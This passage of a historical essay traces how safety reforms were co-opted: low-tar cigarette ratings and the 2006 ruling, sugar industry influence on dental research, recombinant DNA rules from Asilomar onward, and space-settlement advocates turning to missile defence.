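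Gori was defending an idea that federal health officials had endorsed two years before the group first met, and his later employment does not prove that the industry had won him over. The group also did not start the rush to low-tar cigarettes. Days before the 1964 report came out, one company launched a very low-tar brand with a ventilated filter, and the FTC's ratings also came before the group. Those ratings probably affected what people smoked far more than the mouse experiments did.

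### How the tar rating failed

The FTC used a machine that smoked every brand the same way. It took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length, and a pad caught the tar and nicotine. The result, in milligrams per cigarette, accurately measured what the machine took in.

A company could lower a cigarette's rating by changing the tobacco or by diluting the smoke with air. Manufacturers usually chose air, which meant they could leave the tobacco much as it was. They put tiny holes in the filter, so that each puff the testing machine took drew in air through the sides and less smoke from the burning end.

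People smoke differently from the testing machine. They want nicotine, and when a cigarette gives them less than they are used to, they take bigger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply, or light another one. Researchers call this compensation. Smokers can also cover the ventilation holes in the filter with their lips or fingers. The physician David Burns told CancerNetwork that the holes were exactly where smokers could block them, and that companies had worked hard to make a cigarette that delivered whatever dose the smoker wanted while still scoring low on the machine.

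An example shows how much this can matter. *Geanacopoulos v Philip Morris Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2017), from a class action over Marlboro Lights, lists the 1994 ratings as 16 mg of tar and 1.1 mg of nicotine for a regular Marlboro, and 10 mg and 0.8 mg for a Marlboro Light. Suppose that a woman smokes 20 regulars a day, takes in exactly what the machine does, and then switches to 20 Lights.

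| Illustrative daily intake | Nicotine | Tar | Cut in tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars, smoked like the machine | 22 mg | 320 mg | – |
| Lights, smoked like the machine | 16 mg | 200 mg | 37.5% |
| Lights, smoked harder for the same nicotine | 22 mg | 275 mg | 14% |
| Lights, with the holes covered | 22 mg | 320 mg | None |

To get back to 22 mg of nicotine, she has to draw 22 ÷ 16 = 1.375 times as much from each Light, which raises her tar to 200 × 1.375 = 275 mg. Smoking 27 or 28 Lights a day the way the machine does would give the same result. The last row assumes that once she covers the holes, the smoke has as much tar per milligram of nicotine as a regular Marlboro's. Real smokers compensate to different degrees, so her figures are only an example.

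The companies could lower the ratings without falsifying a test. The rating measured something that had seemed to go along with harm, but the companies knew the test in advance and controlled the cigarette's design, and they found it cheaper to lower the rating than to reduce the harm. Lung cancer also takes decades to develop, so researchers could not compare the ratings with deaths for a long time. Any safety measure that a maker can satisfy without making its product safer may fail for the same reasons, possibly including the benchmarks that AI developers use to test their own models. In 2001 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, recommended testing cigarettes in a way that reflected how people smoke. It also called for evidence from smokers' bodies, such as chemical traces of the smoke, when a company claimed lower exposure.

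### Low-tar cigarettes and the 2006 ruling

By then low-tar cigarettes had taken over the market. The Institute of Medicine found that brands rated at 15 mg of tar or less made up 2.0 per cent of cigarettes smoked in the United States in 1967 and 81.9 per cent in 1998. That threshold was high enough to include a regular Marlboro, which was rated at 15 mg in 1998. Advertisers targeted smokers worried about their health. In a 1976 advertisement for True, a smoker decided, after everything he had heard, to either quit or smoke True, and chose True. Carlton's advertisements in 1985 cited government tests.

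The first health studies were mildly encouraging. A 1996 review found that people who smoked low-tar brands had a modestly lower risk of lung cancer, though about the same risk of heart disease. But people who switched to these brands also seemed to eat more fruit and vegetables, and some may have misremembered what they used to smoke. Michael Thun and colleagues then compared two large American studies, one from 1959 to 1965 and the other from 1982 to 1988. Average tar ratings fell substantially between the two studies, but the added risk of lung cancer and heart disease did not fall among people of the same sex who had smoked for as long and as heavily.

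The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001) concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no evident benefit to public health. The changes may have done some harm. Adenocarcinoma, a cancer that usually starts in the outer parts of the lung, became more common, possibly because smokers were inhaling more deeply.

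As early as 1979, the Surgeon General warned that people who switched to a less hazardous cigarette might increase their risk if they smoked more or inhaled more deeply. The FTC stopped running the tar and nicotine tests itself in 1987, but companies went on selling "light" cigarettes. The FTC later told consumers that its ratings could not predict how much tar and nicotine they would get from any particular cigarette.

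In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the companies in a racketeering case that the Justice Department had brought in 1999. She found that they had known for decades that low-tar cigarettes offered no clear health benefit. She also wrote that they had discouraged smokers from quitting by misleading the public about these cigarettes (quoted in CNN Money, 2006). Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* barred them from using "low tar", "light", "ultra light", "mild", "natural" or any other word that would lead a reasonable customer to expect a lower risk. It also required them to publish corrective advertisements starting in 2007. They appealed, and the advertisements did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Meanwhile, a 2009 law led to a ban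 on such words across the industry. Hatsukami and Carroll note that companies then used silver and gold packs to suggest a lower risk.

This looks like co-optation in Gamson's terms. The scientists won an official rating, a federal research programme and the companies' cooperation, while smokers gained little or nothing. The companies never needed to control the rating, because they could change the cigarettes it measured.

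Public-health scientists had themselves chosen tar as the target, and the failure to make a safer cigarette was partly technical. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) reports that companies had tried to develop a safe cigarette since at least the 1950s, and that these efforts waned in the 1980s, partly because they had not worked. PBS's *"Safer" Cigarettes* adds that nobody could remove the toxins and keep the taste smokers wanted. Company lawyers also feared that a safer brand would make the others look dangerous in court. The low-tar cigarette therefore seems to have begun as an honest mistake by the scientists, which the companies recognised first and kept going because it sold cigarettes.

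### Sugar and the National Caries Program

Robert Hockett, who spoke for the tobacco companies' research council in 1978, had earlier been the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body. The sugar industry had a similar problem and did not deny that its product caused tooth decay. In its 1950 annual report, the foundation said its dental research aimed to control decay by methods other than eating less carbohydrate.

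In 1966 the director of the National Institute of Dental Research told President Johnson that research could virtually wipe out tooth decay within about a decade, and the institute began to plan what became the National Caries Program. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) reconstructs the sugar industry's response from the papers of a chemist who had sat on the scientific advisory board of the industry's research foundation. The foundation and the confectionery companies paid for research on an enzyme to break up plaque and a vaccine against decay. In October 1969 the foundation held its own expert panel on tooth decay, which included eight of the nine members of the committee setting the government's research priorities. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, had helped to identify the bacterium that made ordinary sugar especially bad for teeth.

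Late that year the industry sent the institute a report on what to study. The institute used 78 per cent of that report in its first call for research, published in 1971. Of the 274 lines in the call that described research priorities, 110 (40 per cent) came from the report, about a third of them word for word and the rest in close paraphrase.

The call left out a standard test for ranking foods by how much tooth decay they caused. Nobody had opposed developing one at a government workshop in March 1970, and one committee member wanted it so that parents could be warned about the worst snacks. Later in the decade, regulators proposed limits on advertising sugary foods to children, which were harder to argue for without such a test. Heavy lobbying also helped defeat the proposals.

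Most of the research the industry favoured failed. The enzyme worked in animals but not in human trials, and the institute stopped its trials of phosphates in food because the phosphates had no effect. Fluoride treatments and protective coatings for teeth did better. By 1980 tooth decay in children had fallen by more than 30 per cent in under a decade, but 64 per cent of children still had some.

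The industry's effect on the programme is harder to judge. In September 1969, before the industry submitted its report, the institute's scientific director had told a sugar industry meeting that cutting out sugar would solve the problem in theory but was not practical. The committee had also settled on most of the same priorities in October. Kearns and colleagues do not know why the institute took this view, and they relied on one collection of industry papers. The industry may have reinforced a choice that officials were already making. Even so, the shared wording is unusually direct evidence of influence, and the missing food test best fits a charge of co-optation. Unlike the tobacco companies in the Tobacco Working Group, the sugar industry had no official place in the programme.

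### The case for reducing harm

A measure may work even if a company favours it because it protects sales. Fluoride, for example, protected teeth without requiring anyone to eat less sugar.

Snus is a moist tobacco placed under the lip, and the Swedish version contains relatively low levels of some important carcinogens. Hatsukami and Carroll report that smoking, lung cancer and heart attacks fell among Swedish men as snus became more popular, mostly because smokers used it to quit. Snus is not safe, and national trends cannot prove what caused them, but studies of individual users also found less lung disease and lower rates of some cancers than among smokers. The British psychiatrist Michael Russell had explained that "people smoke for nicotine but they die from the tar," and snus supplies nicotine without burning anything. Light cigarettes still burned tobacco, and they were light mostly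 because of air holes that smokers could cover.

Kozlowski and Abrams argue that anti-smoking campaigners, having trusted the false promise that low-tar cigarettes were less harmful, went too far and came to distrust all claims of lower risk. Official warnings correctly called smokeless tobacco "not a safe alternative", but health messages often implied that it was no safer than smoking. Kozlowski and Abrams think this left smokers without information that could have saved some of their lives.

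Their opponents worry that e-cigarettes will attract people who would never have smoked. Past-month use among American high-school students rose from 11.7 per cent in 2017 to 27.5 per cent in 2019. It had fallen to about 8 per cent by 2024, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. Abrams worked at the Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking organisation, when he and Kozlowski made their case, but its *Statement on Harm Reduction* (2021) was much more sceptical. It found that about 4 per cent of adults used e-cigarettes and that adult smoking was falling no faster than before.

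The two sides disagree more about whom to believe than about whether some products are safer, and the companies have given people good reason to doubt them. When the Institute of Medicine began its report on safer tobacco products in 1999, Philip Morris hired lawyers and lobbyists to find ways into the process, and lawyers vetted the science that the companies submitted. One of the report's reviewers came from a law firm that represented the industry. Tan and colleagues cannot show that any of this changed the conclusions, although the companies were pleased with them. The report nevertheless recommended requiring companies to prove any claim of lower risk to a regulator before advertising it. Congress put a similar rule into the 2009 law, and ten years later the Food and Drug Administration allowed such a claim for the first time, by a Swedish maker of snus.

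## Recombinant DNA: from a voluntary pause to a biotechnology industry, 1973 to 1982

The scientists doing genetic engineering experiments warned of the risks themselves, before the field had any products. Cigarette companies, by contrast, already had a product to defend when scientists set out to make it safer.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA, the molecule that carries genes, from unrelated organisms. They used an enzyme to cut two pieces of DNA so that their ends would stick together. One piece was usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy. The researchers put the combined ring, which they called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copied the foreign gene each time it divided. Most used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut.

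### The call for a pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His team also considered putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned to object that the bacterium lives in people. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson was not a neutral historian, because he had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and issued its rules on this work.

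Biologists disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. At a safety meeting in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that controlling cancer might be worth the deaths of five or ten people. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the people who died might have had no part in the research or the fame it brought.

That June, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. Someone called out that scientists could now combine any DNA. Before leaving, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

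In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Watson, Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other viruses. They also called for an international meeting and asked the NIH to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, find ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

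They asked for much less than the atomic scientists had. No government had to give up a weapon, and most of the people who had to stop work were their own colleagues.

### Asilomar and its agenda

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg chose the roughly 150 participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists. A few worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

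The participants argued about whether detailed rules were necessary. Watson now wanted to end the pause without them. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The next morning they approved the organisers' draft with only four or five votes against, including those of Watson and Cohen.

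The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg and four other organisers, recommended that most work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. It said scientists should still put off experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules.

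The conference kept to laboratory safety. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaigning website GMWatch (2025), wrote that it excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and dealt with "the means, not the ends". David Baltimore, one of the organisers, separately asked the US arms control agency about biological weapons, and its lawyer replied that July that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already banned making them with recombinant DNA. The organisers warned that large-scale applications in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, but planned only more research to deal with them.

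Public participation was also missing. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone and that the pause should continue until the public had more say. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it. The narrow agenda probably helped them agree in three and a half days, but it also left researchers in charge of the next step.

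### What the 1976 guidelines required

Fredrickson issued the NIH guidelines in June 1976. They sorted permitted experiments into four levels of possible danger, and each higher level required a more secure laboratory. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes the guidelines.

| Level | Possible danger | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **P1** | Minimal | Ordinary laboratory, open benches, standard hygiene |
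| **P2** | Low | Restricted entry during experiments; safety cabinets for work that produces much airborne spray |
| **P3** | Moderate | Laboratory closed off from public areas, with air flowing inwards; work with open vessels only in cabinets |
| **P4** | High | Separate building or sealed area; air locks, showers, and treatment of waste and exhaust air |

Scientists also had to use weakened organisms for the riskier experiments. Most worked with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had been growing since the 1920s. Experiments generally needed more precautions when the DNA came from species more closely related to humans, because primate DNA seemed more likely than fish or plant DNA to carry something that could infect people. The guidelines banned the most dangerous experiments and any deliberate release into the environment. NIH considered them much stricter than the Asilomar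 recommendations.

Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their NIH funding, but the guidelines did not bind anyone without it. Other federal agencies later agreed to apply them to the research they paid for, but companies remained free to ignore them. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson 1982), reports that industry representatives told the NIH they would follow reasonable guidelines adapted to their needs, and that most companies chose to comply. AI companies later made similar voluntary safety commitments, and nobody outside a company could check whether it was keeping them.

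### Cambridge and Congress

Residents near the laboratories were the first people outside science to challenge these arrangements. In the summer of 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to stop the research at Harvard. Time's *Doomsday* quotes him as saying, "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." The city council obtained a three-month moratorium, later extended by four months, while an eight-member citizens' board studied the matter. The board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines. In February 1977 the council agreed and passed an ordinance only slightly stricter than those guidelines.

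This is useful evidence because the board, whose job was to advise the city rather than advance the research, reached a conclusion close to the scientists' own. Harvard's researchers still resented the delay. *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's article in the university's student newspaper, reports that workers in one laboratory believed the delay had kept them from making a discovery that Californian scientists made in the spring of 1977.

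Other university towns were beginning to write their own rules, and that spring many researchers asked Congress for uniform national ones. They disliked Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, which would have created an 11-member commission, mostly non-biologists, to license laboratories and set safety standards. The commission could have fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. The Senate committee argued in its report that because the NIH paid for much of this research, the NIH's parent department should not regulate it.

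Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, organised the opposition. Fields's August 1977 news report, *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, describes a coalition of more than two dozen scientific groups. They objected that the bill exaggerated the hazards, gave laypeople too much authority and would create an expensive bureaucracy. They preferred a House bill that left the parent department in charge and gave researchers a large share of the seats on local safety committees.

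Harvard also lobbied hard, mainly for federal rules that would override stricter local ones. With two other universities it formed Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. The chairman of a House committee once asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill.

The House bill would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to private research for two years, according to its staff author in Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*. The scientists in Halvorson's coalition could accept most of that, but they objected to giving control to people outside biology. Neither bill reached the floor of the House or Senate, so the requirements still did not legally bind companies. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson III introduced a much weaker bill that would have required companies and others not covered by the guidelines to tell the government what they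 were doing. Congress took no action on that either.

### Looser rules and a new industry

The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially in December 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines. Baltimore and Allan Campbell, another biologist who had been at Asilomar, proposed making the whole system voluntary. The advisory committee refused, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for simpler rules that institutions with NIH funding still had to follow. In June it declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons because it considered the 1972 convention broad enough already.

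Commercial interest in recombinant DNA had grown alongside the rules from the start. One of the experiments that alarmed biologists put toad genes into *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) points out that the same experiment encouraged entrepreneurs, because it suggested that bacteria might one day make useful animal proteins. In November 1974, four months after Boyer and Cohen had signed the letter calling for a pause, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. In April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines, Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs using the method.

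Universities wanted to own inventions made with government funding, and in November 1977 Fredrickson completed *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support*, which analysed whether they should. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* complained that molecular biologists were briefing Wall Street while Stanford and the University of California had patent applications pending. Martin Kenney, who studies the biotechnology industry, writes in *Biotechnology and the Creation of a New Economic Space* that by 1977 talk of medical and agricultural benefits had displaced the argument about safety. The public now worried more about what rapid commercialisation was doing to universities.

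In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent living things they had made. The case concerned a bacterium that could break down crude oil, bred by Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric, one of the few company scientists who had been at Asilomar. He had not used recombinant DNA, but the ruling also covered organisms made with it. Genentech sold shares to the public that October. In December Stanford received its patent, and a new law gave universities a general right to patent inventions from federally funded research. Yih (1980), in *Recombinant DNA*, an article in Science for the People's magazine, lamented that only a small minority still raised important objections while the technology moved into the marketplace. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria, the first drug made this way.

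### Did evidence or interest loosen the rules?

The historian Susan Wright, who studied the origins of these policies for about two decades, argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that social interests, rather than answers to the technical questions, explain the rise and fall of the controls. Scientists remained uncertain about many of the hazards throughout, so in her view the facts alone could not have determined policy. Participants at Asilomar had defined the problem as a technical one for biologists to manage, which kept decisions with researchers who wanted to continue their work and, increasingly, with an industry that wanted to use it.

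Wright's book *Molecular Politics* compares the United States with Britain, where the committee advising on genetic engineering included trade unionists representing laboratory workers. The two countries' policies differed from 1976 to 1978, then became similar again as fear of falling behind foreign competitors overcame the unions' reservations. The comparison supports Wright's claim that it mattered who sat on the committee. It is weaker evidence about why the British changed their minds, because reassuring research was also reaching them in those years.

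Defenders of the scientists say they relaxed the rules because they had learned more. An engineered bacterium has to copy extra DNA that usually does it no good, so it should lose out to its natural relatives. In an example the NIH gave in 1976, an engineered strain that makes up 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its rival falls to one in a million within 207 generations, or little more than a week if the bacteria divide every hour. The argument fails for genes that help the bacterium survive, such as those for antibiotic resistance, which is why the 1974 letter had singled out resistance genes.

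Experiments soon supported the general point. Infectious disease specialists also concluded that K-12 could not settle in a healthy human gut, and that adding a piece of foreign DNA was very unlikely to make it dangerous. Fredrickson dates the decisive change of opinion to a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts.

The order of events helps distinguish these explanations. The Falmouth meeting came before the first relaxation, and the biggest early exemptions were for K-12, the strain the specialists had found reassuring. If the NIH had only been serving impatient researchers, it might have lifted the rules for all experiments at once. The specialists at Falmouth also knew more about epidemics than the gene splicers did, and had less reason to want the rules gone.

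In 1974, Berg and his colleagues asked for a programme of experiments to measure the hazards. The NIH did not publish a plan for one until April 1979, more than three months after it had loosened the rules. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chira in 1978 that the NIH was weakening the guidelines without any scientific criteria, and that the NIH's director wanted the changes approved before Congress could pass a law. An NIH spokesman replied that the proposals were a year old and predated the bill then under discussion.

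The evidence about K-12 was therefore good enough to justify much of the relaxation for laboratory research, but people drew broader conclusions from it than it supported. It did not justify exempting companies. Even if the hazards were small, companies could have told the government about their experiments with little effort, yet Congress would not require even that. Wright's account explains this refusal better than the defenders' account does.

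Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that none of the feared hazards had appeared, but he thought nobody should judge Asilomar by this, because the people there could not have known it. Officials in 1978 could not have known it either, so the technology's later safety record cannot show why they acted as they did.

Whether this was co-optation depends on whose goals it is measured against. Berg and his co-signers got the pause, meeting and guidelines they wanted, though the hazard research came late. In Gamson's terms, that is close to a full response. They were also unusual challengers, since several belonged to the profession that benefited, and Boyer helped to create the industry. Science for the People wanted the public to share in decisions about the technology and got much less. In December 1978, the NIH added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of them non-biologists, just as it was relaxing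 the rules. This resembles the Tennessee Valley Authority giving seats to farmers, although the new NIH members could at least vote.

### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. Their agenda included much that the first conference had left out, such as biological weapons, artificial intelligence, and the use of engineered organisms outside containment, as one of the organisers recounts in the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

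The participants wrote separate "entreaties" rather than voting on a single statement. The organisers would publish these short appeals only if at least 30 participants signed them, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 qualified. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, contributed to entreaties on the combined risks of AI and biotechnology and on mirror life, according to MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar*. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. A Los Angeles Review of Books essay on the meeting, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, warns that hostile states or groups could turn new biotechnologies into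 weapons and that AI could greatly increase the danger. The entreaties are not binding, whereas the 1975 statement became interim NIH policy within a day.

Michigan Public (2025) interviewed one man who had come to believe that researchers alone should not decide how science moves forward. He thought the stakes were much higher than in 1975, and that cheap, widely available tools made another meeting like the one held that year hard to imagine.

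Critics doubted that the new meeting was different enough. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement that questioned the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the meeting and argued that scientists must not regulate themselves. Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, who attended on a grant as one of 50 "Next Generation Leaders", titled her account *The new "Spirit of Asilomar": Move fast, don't ask questions*. Inf'OGM (2025), a French site that follows genetically modified organisms, objected that private companies, rare in the field in 1975, were now everywhere in it. The 1975 participant list supports this, although Stanford had filed its patent application three months before that meeting.

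## Space settlement and missile defence, 1974 to 1987

In 1975, a group of enthusiasts in Arizona organised around the goal of having thousands of people live in space. This required a fleet of large rockets, which only governments had, whereas the biologists who met at Asilomar that year needed little more than permission to resume experiments that fitted on a laboratory bench. Within ten years, some of the group's leaders were campaigning for laser weapons in orbit.

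### Gerard O'Neill's settlements

In 1969 Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton University, calculated that engineers could use existing technology to build structures up to tens of miles in size in orbit. He pictured rotating habitats with people living on the inner surface, held to the ground by the rotation much as they would be by gravity. He published the idea in *Physics Today* in September 1974. According to Brandt-Erichsen's *Brief History of the L5 Society* (1994), a colleague had suggested putting the habitats at L5, a point on the Moon's orbit equally far from the Earth and the Moon. An object can circle that point indefinitely without using fuel.

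Lifting building materials from Earth would have cost far too much, so O'Neill proposed mining them on the Moon or on asteroids, where gravity is weaker. He also needed a source of income, and one early reader, Mark Hopkins, telephoned him to ask, "How are you going to pay for this?" By late 1974 O'Neill had settled on solar power satellites, an idea of Peter Glaser's. These large collectors in orbit would turn sunlight into electricity and beam it to Earth. Workers in space would build them from lunar material, and selling the electricity would pay for the settlement.

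The plan appealed to people who disliked the pessimism of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome that forecast resource shortages. O'Neill offered a way to avoid shortages without anyone having to live on less. Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small electronics firm in Tucson, founded the L5 Society in August 1975, with the stated long-range goal of disbanding it at a mass meeting at L5.

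Many of the society's first members had shown no earlier interest in space. *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986), a history that draws on interviews with participants, mentions environmentalists and advocates of utopian communities. Some leaders had protested against the Vietnam War or campaigned for women's rights. One of the society's slogans was "Declare the Earth a wilderness area". Members expected to live in space themselves, and many hoped to leave the Earth's wars behind. O'Neill kept his distance from the Hensons, whom he later called "those people in Arizona".

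### Sixty flights a year

The plan depended on its first few years, before the lunar mines were producing, when miners, machinery and living quarters would all have to come from Earth. A 1977 summer study for NASA worked out a schedule in which work could begin in 1985 and three power satellites could be running by 1992. About 3,000 people would live in a rotating station made from used fuel tanks of the Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that NASA was then building.

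The schedule depended on the Shuttle making launches much cheaper and flying 60 times a year. Launches could be cheap only if they were frequent, because a reusable spacecraft needs much the same staff and facilities however seldom it flies. The Shuttle first flew in April 1981 and never flew more than nine times in a year. It made 135 flights over thirty years, a total the study's schedule would have reached in 27 months. Launches stayed expensive, so the power satellites could not have paid for themselves.

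The society suffered its worst defeat before the Shuttle had flown. The Department of Energy had spent about $25 million on studies of power satellites, but in January 1980 President Carter's budget left out the next $5.5 million. Hopkins organised a telephone campaign, and one senator's aide complained of having had no peace for a week. The senator changed his vote, but a House subcommittee refused the money.

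The society had already begun to adopt more modest goals, especially a permanently crewed space station, and after this defeat its literature mentioned colonies less and less. It therefore began narrowing its agenda before it had a military sponsor.

The society had also learned the value of strong allies. In 1979 it campaigned against a United Nations treaty on the Moon that its leaders thought would discourage mining there. It hired a Washington lobbyist who was already fighting similar rules for the seabed. The United States never signed the treaty. Thomas Heppenheimer, a writer active in the society, called it "the tail on a very large dog", and Michaud concludes that Congress cared mainly about seabed mining.

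### From power satellites to lasers

Keith Henson had raised the subject of weapons in the society's magazine in May 1976, "with considerable reluctance". He pointed out that a power satellite could also run a laser strong enough to destroy missiles in flight. The Space Studies Institute's *Military Implications of an SPS* (1980) warned that a country relying on long-range missiles would be alarmed if it thought power satellites were secretly carrying such lasers. One member wrote to the magazine that discussing military uses at length might make the society seem to favour them, though he was sure most members did not.

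By June 1979 Henson had lost his reluctance. Critics said that an enemy could attack orbiting lasers, so he proposed "space forts" made of material from asteroids, with the armed forces paying for the machinery to fetch the material. That October he admitted that military bunkers were a long way from "the human habitation of space", but he knew of no other project, apart from the power satellites, that might justify mining in space. Four years later he wrote that riding into space on the military's back "may not be very dignified, but it beats walking". He estimated that the supply line for the forts would take the movement 90 per cent of the way to colonies.

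Carolyn Henson at first opposed weapons in space. She changed her mind after talking in 1978 with Maxwell Hunter, a Lockheed engineer, and John Rather, a physicist who worked on lasers. Both men lobbied in Washington for missile defence and objected to mutual assured destruction, the policy of deterring nuclear war by leaving each superpower open to the other's retaliation. In a 1981 article, "Lase the nukes", she presented lasers as a way out of the nuclear threat and remarked on the irony of an anti-war protester supporting them.

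Michaud attributes this turn to frustration with Presidents Ford and Carter, who approved no major new civilian space programmes. The Shuttle's poor record did not start it, since Keith Henson's first article appeared five years before the Shuttle flew, but that record later gave enthusiasts another reason to want a military customer for large rockets.

### The Citizens' Advisory Council and High Frontier

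After Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980, the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle formed the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy, with support from the L5 Society. It had about 50 members, including the novelist Robert Heinlein and two former astronauts. Thirty of them met for a weekend in January 1981 at the novelist Larry Niven's home. Their report recommended space as the answer to many of America's problems. Advocates of space settlement had once hoped to leave the Cold War behind, but some were now proposing to use space to win it. The report predicted that a major war before the end of the century would probably end in the "total and quite bloodless triumph" of whichever country owned the space lasers.

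Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency and advised Reagan's campaign, started a separate project in 1981. He named it High Frontier, also the title of O'Neill's 1977 book, though Michaud thinks Graham may have borrowed the title unwittingly. Koglin (2021) writes in a university thesis, *High Frontier*, that the White House ordered the study, whereas Michaud describes a private venture funded by companies and wealthy individuals.

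Graham's report, published in March 1982, proposed 432 satellites that would destroy missiles by firing projectiles into their path. Lasers could follow. It also called for solar power satellites, a space station and better launch vehicles. Glaser took part in the study, J. Peter Vajk of the L5 Society contributed to its economic section, and Pournelle says he wrote the preface. According to The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light*, Graham also hired some of the society's staff, who brought experience of campaigning and mailing lists. Pournelle later said Graham had built High Frontier out of "the remains of the L5 Society", but this was an exaggeration, since the society still had about 9,500 members in 1984.

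The civilian proposals soon lost ground. In July 1983 Carolyn Henson, now using her maiden name, Meinel, became the first executive director of High Frontier's political fund-raising committee. She wanted the committee to be non-partisan but left after about two months because she thought the "New Right" had taken it over. By the following spring, the committee's head, former congressman Robert Dornan, had admitted that High Frontier's economic side had not progressed.

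### How much influence did the enthusiasts have?

On 23 March 1983 Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme, formally began in January 1984. Critics called it Star Wars. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan’s Strategic Defense Initiative* describes immediate disputes over whether it could work and whether it would start an arms race in space.

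*From the Club of Rome to Star Wars* (Westwick, 2018) shows that space-colony enthusiasts mixed with weapon designers and military planners in the 1970s. Heinlein later claimed that the citizens' council's report had led directly to Reagan's speech. According to Pournelle, the council had direct access to Richard Allen, the president's national security adviser, and Allen reportedly gave Reagan its report. But The Space Review reports that the historian Peter Westwick found "no contemporary evidence" that the council had directly affected the decision. He gives more weight to advances in electronics, radar and infrared sensors, worries that American missiles were vulnerable, and moral objections to the arms race.

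Westwick still thinks the enthusiasts helped prepare the ground for the Initiative. Henson's 1976 article was one of the earliest public discussions of lasers in orbit. Lowell Wood, a weapons physicist whom Westwick counts among the society's prominent members, became a leading advocate of the Initiative. In 1978 Vajk wrote that lasers in space would make long-range missiles "totally obsolete", five years before Reagan used the word "obsolete". But a senator had also used it in May 1981, when describing Reagan's own views. One common word is much weaker evidence of influence than the sugar industry's report, parts of which reappeared almost unchanged in a government call for research.

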